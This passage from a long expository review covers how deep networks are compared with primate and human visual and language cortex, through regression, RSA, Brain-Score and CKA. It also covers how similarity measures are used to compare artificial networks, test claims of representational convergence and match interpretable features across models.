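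Yamins and colleagues tested whether categorising well is enough to predict IT neurons, which distinguish between categories. They constructed a hypothetical model that gave every picture's category correctly. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained effectively none of the variance in V4. The network must therefore have captured something about these areas besides the categories.

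The team also used the network's predicted responses to build a dissimilarity matrix. Its similarity to the matrix for IT was close to the noise ceiling. They concluded that much of the variance the network failed to predict at individual sites might not matter for recognising objects. This test is not fully independent, because the regression had already weighted the network's units to fit IT responses. As the four-stimulus example showed, such weights can remove differences that RSA would otherwise detect. However, the match also held for categories that the team had left out of the regression.

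### Comparing networks with the same area by RSA

Later that year, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with IT in humans and monkeys. The smallest had 99 units and the largest nearly 3 million. Fitting weights for so many units would have taken much more data than they had, so they used RSA on the responses to one set of 96 pictures.

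Most of the representations came from older models of the visual system or from standard computer-vision features. Others were the layers of a deep convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs with category labels. The researchers compared dissimilarity matrices using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ_A. For each pair of distances, the model and the brain can agree or disagree on which is larger, and τ_A is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. If there are no ties, a score of 0.24 means that they agree on 62% of pairs and disagree on 38%.

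| Representation | Correlation with human IT |
|---|---|
| Best of the 27 older models | 0.14 |
| All 27 combined | 0.17 |
| Deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| Deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| Deep network, layer 8 (category scores) | 0.13 |
| Deep network, adjusted to fit IT | 0.38 |
| Estimated noise ceiling | 0.26 to 0.48 |

Unlike IT, the older models did not group human faces with animal faces or clearly separate animate from inanimate objects. The deep network came closer to IT, but even its best layer fell just short of the ceiling.

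Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then adjusted the network. Using 884 other pictures, they trained three classifiers on its seventh layer to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. They fitted 11 weights to the human data, one for each of the eight layers and three classifiers, and tested the result on pictures they had left out. The correlation rose to 0.38. The same procedure gave only 0.13 for the older models, so the deep network must have contained useful features that they lacked.

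The researchers described the adjusted network as fully explaining their IT data, meaning that it reached the range of the noise ceiling. That range was low and wide because the scans were noisy, so cleaner data might still reveal a gap between the network and IT. The network also reached that range only after they had adjusted it using category labels and brain data.

Like Yamins and colleagues, they found that more accurate models resembled IT more closely. Across 35 representations, accuracy at telling animate from inanimate objects correlated with similarity to human IT at 0.75 and to monkey IT at 0.68. Seven of the 35 were layers of one network, so the data points are not all independent. But two quite different methods had now produced the same pattern, which makes it less likely that either method created it.

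In early visual cortex, however, the deep network scored 0.17 at most, while one stage of HMAX, an older model built to imitate the visual system, scored 0.22.

### Training on a task instead of on the brain

These results became the basis for goal-driven modelling. Researchers choose a task that the brain performs and a type of network that somewhat resembles the brain, such as one with layers of units that each respond to a small part of the image. They train the network on the task without neural data, then compare its activity with recordings, fitting only the final regression weights. If networks that perform the task better also predict the neurons better, the task may have shaped the neurons too, through evolution or learning.

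Other researchers had tried to describe V4 neurons in terms of the curves and shapes they prefer. Yamins and colleagues proposed an explanation of why the neurons respond as they do, which is that IT may need that input to recognise objects. An explanation of this kind can be correct even if nobody can say in words what a particular V4 neuron prefers.

The evidence depends on the resemblance arising in networks that weren't trained to produce it. Large models trained directly to predict brain activity, such as the winner of the 2025 Algonauts competition and Meta's TRIBE v2, therefore can't support the argument in the same way, even if they predict it very well.

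By 2026 researchers had applied goal-driven modelling to hearing, touch, movement, navigation and language. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the matches between networks and brains are unlikely to be accidental. Neurons and network units both compute complicated, nonlinear functions of the stimulus, and a weighted sum of one set of such functions would rarely match an unrelated set. They also note that early layers of a network tend to match early brain areas, and later layers later ones, which would not be expected if the networks predicted well only because they supplied many features. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far such correlations can show that brains and networks arrived at similar solutions, and they offer a mathematical argument that hard tasks have few solutions.

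The order in which a network's layers match brain areas seems to depend on the task the network was trained on. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different tasks with recordings from V1 and V4. In most of the networks, V4 matched a later layer than V1. But the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on certain tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws. A series of layers is therefore not enough to produce the order.

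It is harder to work out which task the brain is optimised for, because networks trained on several different tasks match it well. The title of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's paper suggested that training with category labels was necessary. According to *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026), self-supervised networks, which learn from images or videos without labels, have since matched or surpassed the earlier networks trained with labels as models of the primate visual system. Another proposal is that the visual system learns to predict what it will see next. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* reports that a network trained to do this matched neurons in visual cortex better than the alternatives tested.

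Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that networks with quite different designs predicted this brain region about equally well once trained and fitted to brain data. They concluded that the networks' shared features, a deep series of layers with local, nonlinear filters, seemed to matter more than their differences. This supports deep networks as a class of model, but it also means that a good score is weak evidence for any one of them.

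### One ranking for many networks

If better object recognition makes a network a better model of the brain, it makes sense to test each new network against the brain. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) set up a public benchmark, *Brain-Score*, to do this. They reasoned that the networks most similar to the brain in function would also have the most similar mechanisms. Its first version tested dozens of networks against recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and against human behaviour.

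Like the test that Yamins and colleagues used, the neural part fits a regression for each recording site, uses a noise ceiling and takes the median over sites. But it scores predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses instead of by explained variance. The behavioural part measures whether the same pictures are difficult for the network and for people, and whether both confuse the same objects. The overall score is the average of the scores for V4, IT and behaviour.

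An average score can hide differences between networks. Suppose one network scores 0.60 on V4, 0.60 on IT and 0.30 on behaviour, while another scores 0.50 on all three. Both average 0.50, although the first predicts neurons better and the second behaves more like a person. Now suppose the organisers add a second set of IT recordings, on which the networks again score 0.60 and 0.50. If all four scores count equally, the first network moves ahead, with 0.525 against 0.50, although neither network has changed. The organisers can prevent this by averaging within each brain area first, but they still have to decide how much each area and behaviour should count.

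DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 topped the 2018 ranking. DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101 were standard computer-vision networks, while CORnet-S was intended to be more like the brain. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues described CORnet-S in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) as the best current model of the visual pathway leading to IT. It has far fewer layers than most of its competitors, and some of its connections feed activity back into the same stage. When they compared variants of the design, this feedback was the main predictor of a high Brain-Score. Activity in the network's IT stage also changed over time much as it does in monkey IT.

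Brain-Score guided the design of CORnet-S, so the model ranked high partly because it was built to do well on that benchmark. Its match to the timing of neural responses is more persuasive if the designers did not use that match to choose the design. Any benchmark has this problem once people build models to do well on it, and the usual remedy is to test the models on new recordings.

In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf and colleagues argued that no single laboratory could do this work alone and proposed Brain-Score as a shared platform. They defined a mechanistic model as one that is built from basic components, such as connected model neurons, and makes predictions that neural and behavioural data could prove wrong. They did not require the model to be simple or easy to explain, because they thought it was not obvious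 that a model of something as complex as intelligence should be.

Brain-Score does not require a network to be interpretable, which removes the obstacle that had put neurophysiologists off artificial networks in 2006. Its developers define any network that has suitable components and makes testable predictions as a hypothesis about mechanism, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. But someone who wants to know what each part contributes to recognising a face would still have to analyse the parts of the top-scoring network.

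### The extension to language

In 2021 Schrimpf and a group of language researchers applied the same approach to brain activity recorded while people read or listened to language. They compared 43 language models, and the best ones predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in some of the recordings. Models that predicted the next word in a text more accurately also tended to predict brain activity and reading times better. The researchers suggested that the need to predict what comes next may also have shaped the human language system.

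A score near 100% depends on the ceiling as well as the model, and Maier and colleagues found that ceilings estimated from other people's recordings can be far too low. Later reanalyses have raised other doubts about what the language scores measure.

The researchers also tested models before training, when their weights were still random, and these predicted brain activity reasonably well. One possible reason is that a large model gives the regression many features to use. To check this, the researchers gave each word a fixed set of random numbers, matching the number of features in GPT2-xl, one of the best models. These did not predict brain activity reliably, so the number of features can't be the whole explanation. Unlike fixed random numbers, an untrained language model combines each word with the words before it, so it responds differently to the same word in different sentences.

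Untrained vision networks can also predict neurons well above chance, though Yamins and Nayebi note that they usually do worse than trained ones. The 2014 candidates had random filters too, so the search for accuracy had improved their design rather than their filters. These results complicate the goal-driven argument because part of a trained network's score comes from its architecture. Only the improvement over an untrained version of the same network can be evidence that learning the task made it more like the brain.

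### Separating size, training and images

Most earlier comparisons used networks that other people had already trained. These usually differ in size, design, training task and training images all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the score. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) varied these factors separately by training eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision network from Meta. It compared the versions with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four others. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows more precisely than fMRI when activity occurs.

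Training made the largest difference. In the largest version of the network, it raised the average correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI activity from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages are low partly because they include many voxels that the network predicts poorly; the best voxel reached 0.45. Size mattered much less. After equal training on the same images, the correlation was 0.096 for a version with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The gain from size was greater in frontal areas than in early visual cortex.

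To test the effect of the images, the team trained three identical networks on 10 million pictures each. One learned from everyday photographs, another from satellite images and another from microscope images of cells. Training improved all three, but the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest this may be because everyday photographs resemble what people's brains have learned from. But the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs. Whatever those people had seen in their lives, a network trained on satellite images might do worse because it has not learned to extract useful features from the test pictures. Showing people satellite images in the scanner would help separate the two explanations.

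The study also tracked how the resemblance developed during training. In the trained network, early layers best predicted early visual areas and the first MEG responses, while later layers best predicted frontal areas and later responses. At the very start of training, this order was reversed. Across 15 brain regions, the further a region was from V1, the more training the network needed to reach half its final score there (a correlation of 0.91). The regions that took longest also tended to be the ones that expand most between infancy and adulthood. The authors suggest that training such networks might help explain how the visual cortex matures, though they had recordings only from adults.

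Because the team controlled how each network was trained, the study gives much better evidence than earlier comparisons about what makes a score rise, but it does not show that the same factors shaped the brain. The team also notes that it tested only one family of networks, and that fMRI and MEG are too coarse to reveal detailed neural mechanisms.

One long-standing doubt about goal-driven models is that no child learns to see from millions of curated photographs. Aw and colleagues trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network received one full frame and 10% of another frame from less than half a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. Its activity matched both human fMRI and macaque recordings, and its early layers corresponded to early visual areas.

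The researchers then trained their network on the children's videos instead of its usual data, and its peak predictivity in the later visual areas fell by about 2%, compared with 10% for V-JEPA2, another self-supervised video network. They say the correspondence between layers and areas supports a "mechanistic mapping" between the network and the brain. The small loss makes it more plausible that a brain could learn in a similar way from a child's experience. But the correspondence comes from correlations between responses, and the team did not test whether a layer and its matching area have the same function.

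### Does better performance still bring better prediction?

The original link between a network's accuracy and how well it predicted brain responses weakened once networks became very accurate. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, tended to have higher Brain-Scores, but that the link was weaker above 70% accuracy. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported that on three benchmarks, resemblance to primate vision was levelling off or getting worse as networks approached or passed human accuracy. They suggest that the newer networks may be solving the tasks with visual strategies that primates don't use.

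Yamins and Nayebi nevertheless describe the link between performance and predictivity as a general finding across vision, hearing and language, and in the DINOv3 results, scores still rise with size and training. These findings are partly compatible. A larger version of one network, trained in the same way, may predict the brain slightly better, while the most accurate networks from many laboratories do no better than their predecessors because their developers have adopted different methods. The gains from size in DINOv3 were also small, so a modest change in training could cancel them out. Networks with low accuracy seem to be poor models of visual cortex, but among very accurate networks, accuracy is no longer a good guide to which is the better model.

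Ranking the networks is also getting harder. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites evidence that very different models achieve similar scores, and that different measures of resemblance rank the models differently. A small lead on one benchmark may therefore reflect the choice of measure more than the network itself.

The recording conditions may have made networks look better than they are. Yamins and colleagues used monkeys that were only looking at the pictures, and counted spikes only up to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The conference abstract *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares monkeys that viewed pictures passively with monkeys that were performing a task. Contrary to expectation, networks trained to recognise objects predicted IT worse during the task. The drop was much larger between 170 and 200 milliseconds than between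 70 and 100, which fits the idea that the networks lack the feedback that shapes later responses. IT activity recorded during the task also better predicted which pictures the monkeys got right, so the networks were worse at predicting the activity more closely related to behaviour.

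## How did similarity measures enter the study of artificial networks?

A researcher comparing two artificial networks avoids many of the difficulties of brain recording, because she can measure every unit without noise and show both networks as many stimuli as she likes. But the twelfth unit in one network may not do the same job as the twelfth unit in the other, even if the networks differ only in their random initial weights. The order of units within a layer doesn't affect what a network can compute, so training may put the same feature in a different place each time or spread it over several units. She therefore needs a comparison that doesn't depend on matching units by position.

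### Distances as an answer to philosophers

An early way to compare networks came from a dispute about meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland had argued that a network represents similar meanings with patterns of activity that are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two networks had the same space of meanings without knowing whether the dimensions of the two spaces meant the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to correspond. They measured the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli in each network, then correlated the two sets of distances. Ten years later, neuroscientists were using the same procedure, under the name RSA, to compare monkeys with people.

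Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with readings of its light at 12 wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Some networks received the readings as decimals, some as binary digits, and some as bumps of activity spread over five units per reading. The rest received only the sample's serial number, which was informative because the samples were numbered in order of colour. For each format, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

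The correlations between hidden-layer distances were all above 0.87 among networks with the same input format, and all above 0.8 between networks with decimal, binary and bump inputs. This was partly because the inputs were already alike. Distances between the input samples correlated at nearly 1 between the decimal and bump formats, and at about 0.6 between binary and either of those. The networks that received serial numbers are a better test, because their input distances were almost uncorrelated with the others. Their hidden layers matched those of the other networks somewhat less well. However, all the networks had to produce the same five labels, and with three hidden units they had little room to arrange the samples differently.

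### Looking for the same unit twice

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried to match individual units across much larger networks. They trained four networks of the same design to classify photographs from ImageNet, starting each from different random weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then correlated the activity of each unit in one network with that of every unit in the same layer of another.

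In the first layer, correlations between units and their closest counterparts ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Matching by mutual information instead of correlation gave mostly the same pairs. So some features develop reliably across separate training runs, while others appear in only some of the networks.

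When Li and colleagues required every unit to have its own partner, some matches became much worse. They suggested that two networks might use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six will end up with an almost unrelated partner.

Individual units can fail to match even when the layers as a whole contain the same information. Suppose one network has a unit for an object's height and another for its width, while a second network has units for height plus width and height minus width. If height and width vary independently and by the same amount, no correlation between a unit in one network and a unit in the other exceeds 0.71 in magnitude. Yet the activity of either pair can be calculated from the other. Li and colleagues found evidence of such groups of units, which cover the same small space of activity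 in different networks but divide it up differently.

### Comparing spaces instead of units

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares such spaces directly. It finds a weighted sum of the units in one network and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across stimuli. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until no dimensions remain. For the networks that encode height and width, both correlations are 1.

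In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced CCA to the study of deep networks, with an extra step. They first discarded the directions in which each layer's activity varied least, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. They then applied CCA and averaged the correlations to get a single score.

They also tested whether the network used the shared directions. In one layer of 512 units, they removed all activity except that along the top 25 directions found by comparing two training runs. Without retraining, the network classified pictures nearly as well as before. It did much worse when they instead kept 25 individual units, whether random ones or the most active. This is better evidence than the correlations that the network uses these directions, because the researchers changed the activity and observed the effect on the output.

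Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the early layers settled first. So they tried to stop adjusting the early layers partway through training, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new pictures.

Averaging was a weakness because it counted every pair of directions equally. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that many of the correlations between directions kept changing long after a network had stopped improving, so those directions were probably noise. Their version, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

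Researchers used a similarity measure to compare networks that had learned a general rule with networks that had only memorised their training data. One group of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Another group trained on the same photographs with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were about equally similar in all the networks. In the later layers, the networks trained on the true labels were more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on the true labels.

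Wider networks, with more units per layer, were also more alike than narrow ones. Across the widths tested, the distance between networks correlated with accuracy at −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggested using similarity to estimate how well networks would do on new data. But width affected both similarity and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that more similar networks are more accurate when their width is the same.

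The team also compared 200 networks of the same design with different learning rates and random starts. Clustering them by PWCCA produced five groups. These were almost identical to the groups in an earlier study, which had sorted the same kind of networks by how well they kept working as researchers silenced more and more units. Because PWCCA is computed only from activity, its agreement with the results of an intervention is useful evidence that it detects differences that matter, at least among networks with a shared design.

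### What should a measure ignore?

CCA similarity stays the same under any invertible linear map of a layer's activity, such as rotating it, stretching it along some directions or reversibly mixing its units. The argument for this invariance is that adjusting the next layer's weights can cancel the change, leaving the network's output unchanged.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps is useless when there are too many units for the number of stimuli. If two response matrices for the same n stimuli both have rank n, meaning that no stimulus's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, then an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a measure must therefore give both matrices the same score when it compares them with any third system.

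The three-unit version of system A shows how this happens. Its patterns for the four stimuli are (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0). Subtracting the mean from each unit's responses makes its four responses add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. Three units with independent responses can therefore be combined to produce any set of centred responses to these stimuli. As a result, CCA will find perfect correlations between this system and every other system, including one that produces random numbers.

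More stimuli would solve the problem in principle, but some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has examples, and it would be odd for comparing two networks to require more images than training them.

Kornblith and colleagues also argued that similarity measures shouldn't always ignore stretching. Training tends to proceed fastest along the directions in which activity varies most, and these directions end up similar across networks with different random starts. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks agree only on these directions or only on directions in which activity barely varies.

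They therefore wanted a measure that ignored rotation and uniform scaling but not other linear changes. Ignoring rotation also takes care of the order of the units, because reordering them is a special case of rotating or reflecting the space. For inspiration they cited RSA, and they listed Laakso and Cottrell's longer article of 2000 among the studies they built on. Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which other researchers had developed for a different purpose. In its linear form it is

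CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖).

X and Y are the two response matrices with each column's mean subtracted. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Y′X has an entry for each pairing of a unit in one system with a unit in the other, and the entry is large if the two units vary together. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating either system leaves all three norms unchanged. Tripling every response in X multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by nine, so the score stays the same.

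For the original two-unit system A, which responds to the four stimuli with (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the centred responses are all ½ or −½. X′X has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √2. In system B the first unit responds three times as strongly, so Y′Y has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and a norm of √82. Y′X has 3 and 1, and its squared norm is 10. The result is

CKA = 10 / (√2 × √82) ≈ 0.78.

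CCA gives these systems a perfect score of 1, as regression did.

### Can the measure find the right layer?

Nobody knows the correct similarity between two networks, so Kornblith and colleagues devised a test with a plausible right answer. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, this should usually be the layer in the same position, whereas a random guess would be right about one time in ten.

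| Measure | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Nonlinear CKA, three settings | 80.6 to 99.3 |

In this test, the older measures could not recover even a very simple correspondence in these networks. CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers, the design behind most language models. All the measures did better than chance on transformers, and one of the two versions of CCA was among the best. The transformers' layers were all equally wide, unlike those of many convolutional networks, so part of the difference may come from how the older measures handle layers of different widths.

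A measure can also pass this test without being sensitive to everything a layer does. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks shared were mainly those with the most variance. In the 64-unit layer just before the output, the shared space had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. Networks that give the same labels should share directions that separate the categories, however they compute those labels.

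### RSA and CKA give the same answer

Neuroscientists kept using RSA while machine-learning researchers adopted CKA, and many people regarded them as different methods. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one extra step makes them identical. This step centres each table of squared distances by subtracting the mean of each row and the mean of each column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. The similarity is the cosine between the two centred tables, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their Frobenius norms.

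In system A, the squared distances from stimulus 1 to stimuli 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 1 and 2. In B they are 0, 9, 1 and 10. Every row has a mean of 1 in A's table and 5 in B's, so centring subtracts those amounts from each entry. The first rows become −1, 0, 0, 1 and −5, 4, −4, 5. Over the whole tables, the products of matching entries add up to 40, and the norms are √8 and √328. The cosine is therefore 40/√2,624, or 0.78, the same value as CKA.

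The earlier RSA score of 0.59 came from an ordinary correlation, which subtracts one overall mean from the six distances and leaves out the zeros on the diagonal. Without centring, the cosine would be 0.91. All these versions start from the same distances but can give considerably different results, so a researcher who reports only that she used RSA hasn't fully specified her method.

Williams also gave an example in which centring removes a misleading similarity. In a simple version, two systems with one unit each respond to three stimuli, the first with 0, 2 and 1 and the second with 0, 0 and 1. Their centred responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The uncentred cosine between their squared distances is one third, the lowest possible value for three stimuli in two dimensions. An ordinary correlation between the same distances is −1. Williams leaned towards centring because it gives a scale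 from 0 to 1, but said the question needed more research.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, interpreted the score in terms of decoding. Suppose we try to read a random quantity from each system using a weighted sum of its units, with a penalty on large weights. Linear CKA measures how well the two readouts agree, on average, over many such quantities. In A, a readout recovers the distinctions made by each unit equally strongly. In B, it recovers the first unit's distinctions nine times as strongly as the second's, so the score falls below 1. CCA has the same interpretation, but with the penalty on the strength of the readout instead of the weights, so rescaling a unit makes no difference.

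So a high CKA supports the claim that a later stage could extract much the same information from either system with similar ease, but not the claim that a later stage actually does so.

### Resemblance works both ways, but prediction may not

CKA and RSA are symmetric, so A resembles B exactly as much as B resembles A, but prediction accuracy can depend on the direction. If a system C consists of only the first unit of A, then A predicts C perfectly, while C predicts only one of A's two units, or half of A's variance. CKA is 0.71 in both directions.

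In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Williams wrote that a high regression score means one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high geometric score means the two organise information in the same way. This difference matters for rankings such as Brain-Score, which are based on predicting brain activity from network activity. A network could score well even if much of its activity has no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give that activity a weight of zero.

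Some measures are symmetric and also behave like distances on a map, so two systems that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Williams recommends these measures because researchers can use them to place many networks and brain regions in a common space and look for clusters. A recent review counted more than 30 similarity measures, and Williams thinks researchers should report several instead of relying on one.

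He also compares similarity scores with a discovery about kidneys. In the 1960s, scientists found that animals with a thicker inner region of the kidney could produce more concentrated urine. This correlation helped them confirm and refine their explanation of how kidneys concentrate urine. In his view, neural similarity scores are valuable only if they help explain mechanisms in the same way.

### Width, depth and design

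Kornblith and colleagues used CKA as a clue of this sort when they studied networks that were too deep. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but further repetition reduced it. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they contributed little. To check, they trained a separate classifier on the activity of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as the CKA scores had led them to expect.

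They also found that early layers learned similar representations from two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while later layers did not. Untrained networks were much less similar, so the shared design can't explain most of the match. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that wider networks were more alike.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) complicated that finding. In networks that were large relative to their training data, long runs of neighbouring layers had almost the same representation, which appeared as a block in a chart of similarities between layers. The study traced these blocks to the single direction along which activity varied most, which each layer preserved and passed on. Networks of different widths and depths were often alike outside the blocks, but the blocks were unique to each trained network. Wide and deep networks with similar overall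 accuracy also made different mistakes, which is another reason not to assume they learned the same thing.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared two designs that can classify images about equally well. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring parts of a picture first and from distant parts later. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer onwards, through self-attention. They found that representations were much more uniform from layer to layer in the transformers. They attributed this to mixing information from across the picture early and to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

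The comparison shows that networks can be equally accurate without having similar representations. But the similarity between a transformer's layers doesn't by itself describe how it recognises objects. A residual connection copies activity forward, so it tends to make successive layers alike whatever else they compute. Kornblith and colleagues had seen a related effect in convolutional networks with residual connections. The layers just after each addition resembled one another, while the layers between additions did not, which produced a grid in the similarity chart.

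### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that representations in different AI models are becoming more alike over time, even between models trained on different kinds of data. As vision models and language models grow, their representations increasingly match in which items are close together and which are far apart. For example, a picture of a beach would come to have a position among other pictures similar to its caption's position among other captions. The researchers proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical description of reality, which they named after Plato's theory of ideal forms.

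One way to test this is to check whether brains fit the pattern too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models approach an ideal representation as they become larger, more capable and more extensively trained, and brains share that representation, then each of these changes should also make models more like the brain. The vision results described earlier only partly support this prediction. Size and training increased similarity to the brain within one family of networks, but among the most accurate networks, greater accuracy no longer did.

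A more basic problem is that bigger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Two systems that respond to 100 stimuli with unrelated random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5 if each has 100 units, and about 0.9 if each has 900. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), CKA no longer rose with model size. The similarity between models' neighbourhoods, meaning which few items are closest to a given item, remained. They concluded that models converge locally, and called this an Aristotelian view.

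*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disputes the idea that convergence is only local. It separates agreement about relations, such as which items are closer than others, from agreement about actual distances. More capable models agreed more about relations, including those that connect the whole set of items, not just close neighbours. But this trend weakened, both locally and globally, as the test required closer agreement about distances. Similarly, the distances in Systems A and B agree much better by rank than by value.

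The two studies agree that there is little support for the strong version of the claim, in which models converge on the same distances, but they disagree about how much of the weaker version holds. Researchers have also begun to extend the question to world models, which predict the results of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours as its main measure, along with stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another to test whether they are interchangeable.

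Even complete agreement between models would not show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis does not adequately explain what determines a representation's content, so researchers risk mistaking a chance correlation for a shared picture of the world. Similarly, in the earlier example of apples that were always both red and ripe, two models might agree perfectly without either representing ripeness. The paper suggests strengthening the hypothesis by examining how each system uses its representations in a task, which is close to the stricter sense of representation that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen prefer.

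### Do networks learn the same circuits?

Convergence matters to researchers who study circuits because it can take months to work out a circuit in one network, and the effort is worth much more if other networks contain the same one. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues used the term "universality" for the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had found units that respond to curves, for instance, in several image networks.

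Work such as that of Li and colleagues seemed to support the idea, but Olah and colleagues did not consider it sufficient. They wanted evidence that the same features, and not just correlated ones, appear in many networks. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects whole dogs would be strongly correlated across ordinary photographs, although they detect different things and would need different circuits. Showing that the circuits are also the same would require finding the same features in each network and checking that similar weights connect them.

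Low similarity can be misleading too. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, on three simple tasks. Both SVCCA and CKA grouped the networks by their type of unit, but Harvey and colleagues describe the networks as solving each task with similar algorithms. A researcher who relied on the similarity scores would have concluded that the networks worked differently.

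A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so units are not always the best things to match. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained two small language models from different random starts and paired features whose activity correlated on the same text. The features matched better than individual units did, which suggests that two networks can have more in common than a comparison of their units shows, as was the case for the networks that encoded height and width.

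Autoencoders add another source of uncertainty, however. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders from different random starts on the same layer of the same language model. In one large case, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. So when a feature has no match in another network, that network may still have the feature, and its autoencoder may have failed to find it. A strong correlation between two features also doesn't show that they are the same, because one could respond to fur and the other to dogs, as in the earlier example with units. To find out, researchers need to establish what each feature responds to and test it on cases that separate the alternatives, such as a furry coat or a hairless dog.

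## How is activity prediction used to test explanations of language-model neurons?

A researcher can find out whether a unit responds to fur or to dogs by reading the inputs that activate it, proposing a description, and checking the description on new inputs. This is feasible for a few dozen units, but even a modest language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used another language model to do this work. They judged each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on text that had not been used to write the description, much as neuroscientists judge an encoding model.

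### Explain, simulate, score

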